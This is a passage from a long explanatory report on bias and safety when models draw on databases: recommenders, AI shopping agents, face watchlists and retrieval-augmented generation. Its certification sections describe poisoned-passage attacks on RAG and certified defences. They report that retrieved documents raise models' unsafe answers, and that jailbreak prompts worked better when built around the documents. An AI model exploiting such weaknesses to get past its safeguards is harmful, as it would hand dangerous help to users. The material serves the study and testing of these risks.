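The collection's own proportions are the easiest baseline to measure. They help show what the model adds, but they are a poor baseline for judging harm to users, who see the combined effect of the ranking and the collection.

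### How a skewed catalog can get a perfect score

A common fairness measure called Skew uses the collection's proportions as its baseline. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, define it for each query as

Skew = max over groups of |log(share of the results / share of the dataset)|

and average it over all the queries. If the results match the dataset, the ratio is 1 for every group and its logarithm is 0, the best possible score.

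For a collection of 90% men and 10% women, the two measures rank the same pages very differently (using natural logarithms):

| Page of 100 results | AbsBias | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 90 men, 10 women | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 95 men, 5 women | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 50 men, 50 women | 0.00 | 1.61 |

The even page gets the worst Skew score of the three, worse than a page with 95 men, because women's share of the even page is five times their share of the collection.

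Skew compares a group's share of the results with its share of the dataset, which suits Zhao and colleagues' aim of removing bias from models. Their method reduced Skew from 0.172 to 0.070 for one version of CLIP, using photographs with gender-neutral captions. A Skew of 0.07 means that the two shares differ by about 7%, for example 32% of the results and 30% of the dataset. This is good evidence that the model adds little bias, but an operator could get the same score with a collection that was almost entirely male.

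### Women authors in catalogs, reading histories and recommendations

With books, researchers can separate the catalog's skew from readers' choices. Ekstrand and Kluver (2019), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, combined library records with data from Amazon and two reading communities, BookCrossing and GoodReads. They sampled 1,000 readers from each site and generated 50 recommendations per reader with several standard collaborative filtering algorithms. These algorithms look for patterns in what people have chosen, such as books that the same readers tend to like.

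Women wrote 22.7% of the books in the Library of Congress catalog whose author's gender was known. Their share was higher among the books that people had rated or added to a shelf, and higher still in the average reader's history on all three sites:

| Share of books by women | Amazon | BookCrossing | GoodReads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All books with reader activity | 30.6% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| Average reader's history | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
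| Recommendations based on similar readers | 40.1% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| Recommendations based on similar books | 36.5% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| Recommendations from matrix factorization | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Recommendations from pairwise ranking | 38.3% | 42.5% | 44.6% |

The recommendations are generally closer to the readers' histories than to the catalog. Amazon readers chose books by women more often than a random draw from the catalog would, and the algorithms learned this pattern. The readers therefore offset some of the catalog's skew. But if publishers unfairly rejected books by women, readers couldn't offset that, because those books would be missing from both the catalog and the reading histories.

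Ekstrand and Kluver also measured how closely each reader's recommendations followed that reader's own history:

logit(share in the recommendations) = b + s × logit(share in the history)

Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), *s* measures how strongly the algorithm responds to the reader's history, and *b* is its lean for a reader with a balanced history. Most algorithms had an *s* above 0.5 when trained on which books people had chosen. With *s* at 0.5 and *b* at 0, a reader whose books are 80% by women would get a list that is 67% by women, and a reader at 20% would get 33%.

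The algorithms responded less to individual readers when they were trained on star ratings. They also favored male authors, so a reader with a balanced history got more books by men.

One algorithm clearly added its own bias. When matrix factorization was trained on BookCrossing's star ratings, only 28.6% of its recommendations were books by women, although women had written 40.5% of the rated books. It filled 50,000 recommendation slots with 69 different books, so its recommendations reflected neither the catalog nor the readers' tastes.

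Balancing the recommendations by gender reduced their accuracy only slightly. When the algorithms learned from readers' choices, lists with as many books by women as by men were about 2% to 8% less accurate, measured by how highly they ranked a book the reader had chosen. Lists that matched each reader's own mix were at most about 4% less accurate.

The gender shares depend on incomplete records. The researchers could identify the author's gender for only about 29% of the Amazon books and 35% of the GoodReads books, and don't know whether women are more or less common among the rest.

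### When popular items crowd out the rest

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favor items that are already popular. It can arise even if the catalog gives every group a fair share. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* that some items naturally attract more people, but a recommender can make the imbalance larger.

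Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, measured this for 19,972 users of the music site Last.fm and about 100,000 songs. They compared the songs that each algorithm recommended with the user's own listening history. The table shows how much more or less popular the typical recommended song was, along with a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1:

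| Algorithm | Change in median popularity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random songs | −87% | 0.000 |
| Pairwise ranking | −4% | 0.129 |
| Similar songs, fixed formula | +5% | 0.301 |
| Similar songs, learned from data | +100% | 0.365 |
| Matrix factorization | +317% | 0.184 |
| Neural network (autoencoder) | +736% | 0.191 |
| Most popular songs for everyone | +975% | 0.045 |

Every algorithm drew on the same songs, so the catalog can't explain the large differences in their popularity bias. A strong bias wasn't necessary for accuracy either, since the second most accurate algorithm, which compared songs with a fixed formula, recommended songs only slightly more popular than those people already played.

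The recommender that picks songs at random reproduces the catalog's proportions most faithfully, but it is useless. Most songs have few listeners, while 161 of the roughly 100,000 songs account for about a tenth of all plays. Lesota and colleagues therefore use each person's listening history as the baseline instead of the catalog.

The bias toward popular songs was stronger for women in four of the five personalized algorithms. With the neural network, the typical song recommended to women was about 793% more popular than the songs they usually played, compared with 716% for men. Men made up 78% of the users, but the experiment doesn't show whether this imbalance caused the difference.

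Popularity bias can grow over time because people play what the system shows them, and the system then treats those plays as further evidence of popularity. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a field test at a North American retailer in which recommendations increased sales of niche products, but increased those of popular products even more. The overall variety of sales fell, although the niche products were still in the catalog.

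Recommending popular items isn't always harmful. They may be better or cheaper than the alternatives, and they are a reasonable first guess for a new user. The harm is clearer when musicians from an underrepresented group can't reach listeners who would like their songs.

### Half the uploads but few of the streams

A large change in what enters a catalog need not lead to a similar change in listening. The music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to the company's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These make up more than half of all new tracks on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams.

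Deezer uses software to detect these tracks and keeps them out of its automated recommendations and editors' playlists. It removed more than 42 million of them from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. People can still find them by searching, but Deezer plans to let users hide them from search results before the end of 2026.

Even AI music's small share of streams overstates how many people choose to listen to it. Up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

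The figures don't show how much of this is due to Deezer's policy, since many of the tracks might have found few listeners anyway. AI tracks also make up a smaller share of the whole catalog than of new uploads. If the software misses an AI track, Deezer can recommend it and will count its streams as plays of human-made music.

Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of music streaming users thought they had none. One track may be a small part of a playlist with hundreds of songs, but the findings suggest that few people notice when AI music reaches them.

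### Language models that choose from a catalog

Language models have begun to rank posts and choose products, which adds their own preferences to the catalog's skew. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) measured these preferences with 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter users who had reported their age, sex, race and politics in a survey. Three models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) repeatedly picked ten posts from a pool of 100. The researchers compared the users whose posts the models chose with those whose posts they passed over, so the pool's make-up couldn't produce any difference between the two groups.

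The models favored some groups even when they were given only the text. The share of authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts, and the share of Black authors was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. One likely reason for the age gap is that the models disproportionately chose posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of the posts by people aged 65 and over but 15.3% of those by people under 25.

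Popularity information generally widened the differences between groups. When the models were given only text, the authors they chose averaged about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those they did not choose. Adding likes and reposts raised the chosen authors' average to about 116,000. A few very large accounts strongly influence these averages. Adding the authors' race, sex and other characteristics made little further difference, so hiding those details would not make the ranking neutral.

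A model's preferences can also work against the catalog's skew. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) used a pool of Twitter posts in which 43.4% of the authors leaned right and 17.9% leaned left. The models chose left-leaning authors more often than their share of the pool would predict. The exact shares are uncertain because software inferred these leanings from profiles and sample posts, and it left more than a third of the authors unclassified.

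Shopping agents narrow the choice even further because they may buy only one item. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave three models the same eight products in random positions on a mock shopping page. An even split would give each product 12.5% of sales. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold, even though they appeared on every page.

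The researchers estimated that Claude was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini. Telling the models to ignore position only slightly reduced the effect. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from its preview version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and sales shifted between products that hadn't changed.

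Agents that negotiate with sellers may not compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal under some conditions, so a seller who replied quickly could beat one with a better offer.

Language models may still serve some shoppers and sellers better than the systems they replace. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models often show less popularity bias than traditional recommenders, but can also amplify it. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), models choosing between sellers on Amazon gave more weight to ratings and price, while Amazon's algorithm strongly favored products that Amazon sold or shipped.

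Sellers can also edit their catalog entries to suit the models. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions using data on competitors' sales. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments.

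## Can a test of the model alone certify the deployed system?

A test of the model alone can certify a deployed system only if the system's results would be acceptable with every database it might use. That is rarely true, so testers usually have to examine the database as well or prove a limit on the harm it can do.

### Why testing the model isn't enough

Suppose a model meets a standard, such as a maximum rate of false matches or a minimum share of correct answers, when it uses database D₁ but not when it uses database D₂. A test that leaves out the database must give the same result for both systems, so it will either pass the bad system or fail the good one. Adding more test questions doesn't help, because the two systems differ only in their databases.

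Lewis and colleagues' test on world leaders is a real example. An operator who requires 50% accuracy for the 2016 leaders should accept Lewis and colleagues' system with the 2016 copy of Wikipedia and reject it with the later copy, although the model is the same in both cases.

Testing the model with a sample database that the operator doesn't use has the same weakness as testing the model alone. A valid certificate must therefore name the exact database it applies to, set limits that the database must stay within, or hold for every database the system is allowed to use.

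### Fair parts can make an unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that fair components can form an unfair system. They call a component fair if people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of a favorable outcome.

Dwork and Ilvento's main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and a job advertiser bids to reach each of them half the time. A grocery company bids for Ana 80% of the time and for Ben 20% of the time, because she buys more groceries. If the grocery company wins whenever both bid, Ana sees the job advertisement 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time, and Ben sees it 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. This happens even though each advertiser treats people alike when they are equally suitable for its own advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento proved that changing the rule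 for who wins when both bid can't rule out such cases.

Drozdowski and colleagues conclude that fair one-to-one comparisons don't guarantee a fair search, because of the watchlist imbalance effect. The effect is similar to what happens in college admissions. Even if every college judges applicants fairly, a student who applies to more colleges has a better chance of at least one offer.

Under the theorem, fair parts can still combine into a fair system. For example, if every student already has at least a 50% chance of an offer in a fair admissions system, adding another fair college that accepts each student at least half the time keeps the system fair. Unfair parts can also combine into a fair system. Testers can therefore draw conclusions about a system from its parts only if they know how the parts combine.

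### Certifying one exact database

The simplest valid certificate comes from testing the model and the operator's database together, and it applies only until someone changes either one. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) defines the certified configuration of a RAG system to include the model, the retriever, the documents and the threshold, and treats a change to any of these as a new configuration.

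This is a serious limitation for databases that change every day, but some certificates go out of date faster than others. If the false match rate is one in a million, adding one person to a face gallery raises the average visitor's chance of a false match by about one in a million, so an FPIR measured on Monday will still be nearly right on Friday. But one new document can change the answer to every question about its subject, as the BBC journalist's article about hot dogs did. An accuracy certificate for a chatbot that searches the open web could therefore be out of date within hours.

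### Certifying a range of galleries

Testers can sometimes avoid repeating the test by proving that the results stay acceptable within stated limits. This approach suits face search well because a tester could measure the error rates for pairs of photographs once, then use Drozdowski and colleagues' formula to estimate the inequality between groups in untested galleries.

A cruder limit doesn't require knowing the gallery's make-up at all. Let *p* be the highest false match rate within any group or between any two groups, and let N be the largest number of people that the operator may enroll. Then, for every group,

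FPIR ≤ N × p

This follows because the chance of at least one false match can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate comparisons, even when the comparisons aren't independent. If *p* is one in 100 million and the gallery holds at most 100,000 people, the FPIR is at most 0.1% for everyone. One group's FPIR could still be several times another's, but both would be very low.

The limit assumes that each score depends only on the two photographs and that the operator's photographs are as good as those in the test. It may not hold for a gallery full of blurred images, such as Rite Aid's. Larger galleries also need much stricter thresholds. Keeping the FPIR below 0.1% in a gallery of 10 million people requires a false match rate below one in ten billion. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 billion independent comparisons without a false match.

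A strict threshold also misses more enrolled people. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the old police algorithm, the threshold that avoided all false matches missed about 8% of enrolled people. A casino might accept that, but a police force trying to identify a missing child might not. The limit doesn't help with searches that have no threshold.

### Certifying answers from retrieved documents

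Several research groups have proved limits on the damage that bad documents can do in RAG. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method in which the language model reads small groups of passages separately. One version collects keywords from the separate answers, discards those that appear in only a few, and asks the model for a final answer based on the rest.

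Suppose the retriever fetches ten passages about the world's highest mountain and the model answers from each one separately. Six answers mention Everest and none mentions Fuji. An attacker who replaces one passage can lower Everest's count to five and raise Fuji's to one. If the system keeps only keywords that appear in at least three answers, it will keep Everest and discard Fuji whatever the planted passage contains.

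On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and ordinary RAG answered 69%. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct under any attack within the allowed limit. Ordinary RAG had no such guarantee. Their tests mostly allowed one malicious passage in ten. The method can work only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones, and in a data void, planted pages may be the majority.

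*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for documents that agree with one another. The model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. If attackers control no more than a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, the chance that a malicious document is kept falls rapidly as the number of documents grows.

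To meet the condition when eight of ten documents are sound, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of pairs of sound answers. When 80 of 100 are sound, the limit falls to about 0.6%. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was right on about 91% of ordinary test pairs and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. Those scores cover other kinds of mistakes too, but they suggest that the condition may be hard to meet. In experiments, the method still resisted attacks better than earlier methods.

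*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method with a weaker guarantee. The method turns combinations of the retrieved passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then chooses a combination close to most of the others. Tan, Zheng and colleagues prove a limit on how far bad passages can shift these numbers, but not that the final answer is true. The guarantee holds only if more than half of the combinations are free of bad passages. With ten passages in combinations of three, one bad passage leaves 84 of the 120 combinations clean, but two leave only 56, which is too few. In one experiment with a fifth of the retrieved passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%.

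*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) certifies average performance instead of resistance to attack. The operator runs the whole system on sample questions with known answers, and a formula gives an upper limit on the average error for similar questions. For example, if the system gets 10% of 1,000 sample questions wrong, the limit is about 12% with 90% confidence.

This guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the sample. Kang and colleagues also derive a looser limit for questions that differ somewhat, but it becomes uninformative when the difference is large. Changing the documents is a separate problem because the same question may then get a different answer. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets similar conditions for a newer method, which needs recalibration after a shift and is no longer justified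 when the retriever fails to find the evidence.

Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval probably lowers their limit on the error compared with the same model alone. But the proof is for a single-layer transformer and assumes that the retriever works reasonably well, so it doesn't show that retrieval makes today's much larger models safer. Their experiments measured how closely the generated text matched a reference text, not whether it was harmful.

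### Can a certificate hold for every database?

A system that is meant to follow its sources cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly with every database. If a company cuts its annual leave from 25 days to 20 and updates the database, its chatbot should change its answer. If someone enters 15 by mistake, the same behavior produces a wrong answer. To be right in both cases, the chatbot would need another source for the correct number.

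Narrower guarantees could hold for every database. A developer might promise, for example, that the system reports its documents accurately, or that it never explains how to build a bomb. But experiments show that documents can change even whether a model refuses a request for bomb instructions, so testing refusals without documents may miss failures.

### Safe models with safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 language models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five most relevant of about 20 million Wikipedia paragraphs. Software classified each answer as safe or unsafe and checked whether the retrieved paragraphs contained harmful answers.

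Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with documents. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Without documents, it gave unsafe answers in seven of 16 risk categories, and with documents in all 16. The paragraphs were safe for about 95% of the questions, so harmful documents explain only part of the increase. The table separates the results by the safety of the documents:

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
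|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. In one case, a model given a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS gave advice on using GPS to escape the police. Models also added dangerous details from memory, even when told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that requests to summarize sources don't resemble those the models learned to refuse in safety training.

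The figures for safe documents may be somewhat too high. The researchers counted a document as unsafe only if two software judges agreed, so they may have counted some harmful ones as safe. The instructions to the model changed along with the documents, and that change may account for part of the effect.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated these explanations more carefully. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions, with no documents or with one of three sets of Wikipedia articles. They chose the articles directly, so the quality of a retriever couldn't affect the results. The table shows how often two of the models gave the correct answer to a harmful question:

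| Documents | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| One contains the answer | 41.3% | 82.9% |
| On the topic, without the answer | 4.3% | 17.3% |
| Unrelated | 0.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave harmful responses most often when an article contained the answer. When the articles were on the topic but didn't contain the answer, three models gave harmful responses at roughly the same rate as without documents, or a lower one. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher than without documents, and Qwen's was clearly higher. The effect of safe documents therefore depends on the model, and is less general than An and colleagues' results suggest.

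Every model was safer with unrelated articles than with no documents, partly because the models more often replied that the articles didn't contain the answer. A test with a harmless collection could therefore make a system look very safe, even though the same model would answer many of the same questions if someone added the wrong article.

AI agents, which search for information and carry out tasks, can have similar problems. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that access to a single retrieved document was enough to weaken safety, and that making retrieval much more accurate didn't prevent this. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents retrieved records of their own earlier tasks. Some records were harmless in themselves but led the agents to take unsafe actions in a more sensitive setting.

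### Wrong entries can escape every certificate

None of these approaches can be relied on to find a false record, such as Facewatch's accusation against Danielle Horan. Testing the exact database would reveal the error only if someone checked the accusation against outside evidence, such as her bank statement. Limits on the size or make-up of the gallery wouldn't reveal it either. A guarantee of accurate matching with every gallery would hold even for a gallery full of false accusations.

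Methods that compare documents can remove a false one only if enough of the others contradict it. If most of a company's files still contain last year's leave policy, the system may discard the only up-to-date document.

### What model tests are good for

Model tests are still useful because they let buyers compare products under the same conditions. If two face recognition developers each tested their software on a different customer's gallery, nobody could tell whether the better result came from the software or the photographs. Other researchers can also repeat a test on a fixed dataset, which they couldn't do with a police database that is private and changes every day. One test can inform thousands of customers who couldn't afford to run their own.

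A model test can also rule out a product. Suppose a face matcher wrongly matches two different women once in 10,000 comparisons. In a gallery of 10,000 women, about 63% of searches for women who aren't enrolled would produce a false match. An operator planning a gallery of that size can reject the matcher without testing the gallery.

Language models that are unsafe on their own often remain so with documents, but their safety rankings can change. An and colleagues found that the order of the models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same, and Zephyr was the least safe both with and without documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser, however, found that Qwen was the third safest of their five models without documents and the least safe when an article contained the answer.

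Failing a model test doesn't always mean that the deployed system will fail. An and colleagues found that prompts written to get past a model's safeguards worked on the model alone but stopped working when the system added documents. Attackers had more success when they designed the prompts around the documents. A tester who uses only the original prompts could overestimate the risk from those prompts and miss the risk from prompts designed around the documents.

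### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harmful content is on the linked page, which is never part of the model's input. A model that refused to write any such email would have to refuse ordinary ones too. They therefore recommend putting most defenses outside the model, such as email scanners that check links.

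However, their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They also accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever the context. They don't consider safety training or model tests useless.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. He objects to blanket statements that exclude either.

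The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because improving a system and certifying it are different tasks. An and colleagues' results support both. With safe documents, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers about 16 times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so choosing or training a better model can prevent a lot of harm. But Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers at the same rate without documents, so testing the models alone couldn't have shown which was safer with documents.

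### How to test the whole system

A database-swap test shows how much the database contributes to the system's output. Testers keep the model, queries, instructions and threshold the same and change only the records, as Zhang and colleagues did with stereotyped and reversed sentences. Useful databases to compare include the current one, an older copy, a balanced version and one with planted errors. Testers should repeat the swap with more than one model, because the same documents can affect models differently, as they did with Llama and Qwen.

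Outside researchers can't always run such tests. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking their questions would have violated the companies' terms of service. They invite researchers with internal access to run the test and publish the results.

A swap test can be used to identify the causes of harm, but certification also requires a test on the operational database. For a face watchlist, volunteers who aren't enrolled could walk past the shop's cameras, so any match would be false. If 3,000 independent searches produce no matches, the testers can be 95% confident that the FPIR for similar people is below about 0.1%. To make the same claim about every group, they would need that many searches for each. The test should also include the staff, since Rite Aid's employees often acted more harshly than instructed in the alerts.

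Auditors should separately check a random sample of entries against outside evidence. If they check 300 entries and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. In California's gang database, 13 of 100 sampled entries were unjustified, which suggests a true rate of roughly 7% to 21% if the sample was random. A few entries may cause most of the alerts, as at Rite Aid, so auditors should also sample from the alerts.

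Once the system is running, the operator needs to notice when it gets worse. But an operator who checks the error rate every day will eventually see a bad week by chance, even if the system hasn't changed. Dubey and Huo address this problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that the system is making more errors than its certificate allows.

Suppose the certificate allows errors on 10% of questions and the gambler starts with $1. With one possible stake, each error doubles the money and each correct answer reduces it by a ninth. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average change is zero, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The chance that the gambler ever reaches $40 is then at most one in 40, however often the operator checks. If the error rate rises to 20%, the gambler typically reaches $40 after about 90 questions, at which point the operator raises an alarm.

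Dubey and Huo tested a more flexible version with recorded scores from a small language model. It raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 simulated deployments with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 with a harmless change or no change. They have not yet tried it in a live service. The method works only for questions with a fixed list of possible answers, and only if the operator later learns the correct answer. It couldn't have monitored Rite Aid's alerts reliably, because staff recorded no outcome for most of them.

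The operator also has to retest after changing the system. Dubey and Huo recommend choosing the new configuration before collecting fresh test questions, so that nobody can pick the version that happened to do well on them. When they replaced a model with a smaller one and recalibrated it on fresh questions, it missed the right answer 9.9% of the time on average, just under their target of 10%. With a threshold based on the old model's scores, it missed the right answer 16.4% of the time.

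An operator who tests repeatedly needs a lower chance of error in each certificate. If the operator certifies 100 successive versions and each certificate has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, at least one will almost certainly be wrong (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%). Limiting that chance to 0.05% per certificate keeps the total risk below 5%, but each test then needs more questions or a looser limit on the system's errors. If the database changes every day, the operator may have to decide in advance which changes are large enough to require a new test, and rely on monitoring to catch the effects of the rest.

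## What reduces the harm, and what does the law require?

Operators can change the database, the search, the language model or the way people act on the results. Most of these remedies help with either composition skew or entry errors, but not both:

| Remedy | Effect on composition skew | Effect on entry errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gallery | Fewer false matches for every group, but similar ratios | Limits how widely a wrong entry causes alerts | Misses people who travel |
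| Deletion dates | Can reduce or increase it | Removes old wrong entries | Loses some correct matches |
| Image-quality checks | None | Remove poor photographs, but not false accusations | Leaves some offenders out |
| Proof before enrollment | Little | Prevents many false accusations | Staff time |
| Notice and appeal | None | Corrects an entry after someone complains | Staff time |
| Synthetic entries | Equalize false alarms by adding more | None | More false alarms |
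| Stricter threshold | Fewer false matches for every group | Reduces mismatches from poor photographs | Misses more enrolled people |
| Group-specific thresholds | Can equalize false matches | None | Requires sorting people by race or sex |
| Retriever that leans the other way | Can offset it | None | Slanted sources |
| Preference training | Reduces its effect slightly | None shown | Retraining the model |
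| Independent evidence | Prevents some of the harm | Prevents some of the harm | Slower investigations |

### Changing the database

A smaller database produces fewer false matches with any model that compares photographs one by one. In NIST's example, a casino with 500 enrolled cheats can expect about five false alarms among 10,000 visitors a day. If a chain pooled 50,000 cheats from a hundred casinos and each casino searched the full list, each would have about 490 false alarms a day. Separate lists would avoid nearly all of these but would miss a cheat who visits a casino in another city. The chain could compromise by sharing only the most serious cases.

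In a smaller gallery where nine in ten entries are men, men will still have several times as many false matches as women, but both numbers will be low. A local list also limits the harm from a bad entry, such as Rite Aid's photograph from the Bronx.

A deletion date removes an entry unless someone has a reason to keep it, so the person listed doesn't have to discover the error and complain. It works only if the software can apply it. UK police kept millions of custody images after the RMC ruling, partly because their national database couldn't delete records in bulk. Deletion also prevents some correct matches. An operator can estimate how many by checking how old entries were when they produced correct matches.

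Deleting entries can make a database more racially skewed. If Texas deleted the arrestees from its DNA database, for example, the Black share would rise, although fewer people of every race would be exposed to searches.

Image-quality checks would have rejected many of Rite Aid's blurred photographs and the Scottish custody images that a software fault had shrunk. Police can retake a rejected picture while the person is in custody, but a shop usually can't photograph a thief who has already left, so a strict check leaves some thieves off the shop's list.

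Better photographs don't prevent false accusations such as the one against Danielle Horan. In the earlier shop example, about 500 of the 510 wrongful alerts each month came from unjustified entries. If staff checked receipts and video before listing anyone and caught four in five of those entries, they would prevent about 400 wrongful alerts a month, while a perfect matcher would prevent only ten. These checks would take staff time, and the shop would have to leave out some real thieves because the evidence against them was too weak.

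Checks before enrollment also miss errors. Meta's two-reviewer rule, for example, did not stop the Colombian police cartoon from being wrongly added to its database. Written notice, which the Rite Aid order requires, and a right of appeal let the affected person correct errors that reviewers missed, but only if a successful appeal also changes the database entry.

### Would synthetic faces balance a gallery?

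Drozdowski and colleagues suggest balancing a gallery with synthetic data but leave testing the idea to future work. Their formula gives an FPIR of 8.7% for men and 1.9% for women in the earlier example's gallery of 90,000 men and 10,000 women. Adding 80,000 computer-generated women would raise both rates to 9.4%, so this remedy, like a universal DNA database, would equalize exposure by increasing it.

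Most of the new false matches for women would be to people who don't exist. If the operator ignores those matches, the rates return to 8.7% and 1.9%. The false matches to real enrolled people don't change. Synthetic faces could still be useful in a test gallery, where developers measure how a system performs with different mixes of people.

Adding documents to balance a collection has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that even sentences that contradict stereotypes can make a model guess more often.

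### Group-specific thresholds

A stricter threshold misses more enrolled people, but it applies the same rule to everyone. Drozdowski and colleagues also suggest thresholds that vary by the demographic group of the people being compared. They didn't test this either.

The National Physical Laboratory's results for the old police algorithm show how separate thresholds for each racial group could work. At a threshold of 0.75, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for white people was 2.4%. For Black people, it was 5.5% at 0.80 and 0.6% at 0.85. A threshold of 0.75 for white people and one between 0.80 and 0.85 for Black people would therefore have given both groups a rate of about 2.4%. Black women would still have had more false matches than Black men, so the police would have needed separate thresholds by sex as well. They would also have had to recalculate every threshold whenever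 the gallery changed.

This would make false matches more equal but could make missed matches less equal. With a stricter threshold for Black people, police would fail to recognize more enrolled Black people, including missing people they were trying to help. The system would also have to guess each person's race and sex from a photograph, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. People of mixed ancestry might not fit any of the groups.

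Setting different match thresholds by race also raises legal objections. American courts apply their strictest test to government rules that treat people differently by race. In Britain, an organization generally can't justify treating someone less favorably because of race, even with a good reason. Supporters can reply that a single threshold already exposes people to different risks depending on their race. But a police force would still have to defend a rule under which the same similarity score counts as a match for a white person and not for a Black person.

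An operator could avoid racial categories by setting a separate threshold for each entry. The software would compare each enrolled photograph with photographs of a large set of strangers, then require a higher score for any entry that resembled many of them. This would have flagged Rite Aid's Bronx entry whatever the person's race. However, the result depends on the strangers in the test set, who should resemble the people the cameras will see.

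### Changing the retriever

In RAG, Kim and colleagues found that the best way to correct a biased language model was often to give it a retriever with the opposite bias. A neutral retriever wasn't enough. Their formula shows why. If L is the model's bias without documents and s is its sensitivity to them, the answers are neutral on average only when the top-ranked documents have an average bias of

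E = −L / s

Suppose scores run from −1 (always left-leaning) to 1 (always right-leaning), and a model scores −0.3 without documents. With neutral documents, its answers would still score −0.3. If s is 0.5, the documents need an average score of 0.6 to cancel this bias. If s is only 0.2, they need an average of 1.5, which is impossible on this scale. The method therefore works poorly for models that follow the documents only loosely, as the Gemma models did on political questions.

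Kim and colleagues could often change a retriever's bias while the retriever stayed useful for finding relevant text. They didn't have to retrain the language model, which a company may rent and be unable to change. But a retriever adjusted for one model may be wrong for the next, since L and s both change. Changing the documents also changes E. If every document leans left or right, an average of 0.6 means that 80% of the top-ranked documents lean right, so a user who opens the sources will see a slanted selection even if the answer is balanced.

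Choosing image results in pairs also corrects skew at the search stage, but a RAG system has to combine its documents into one answer.

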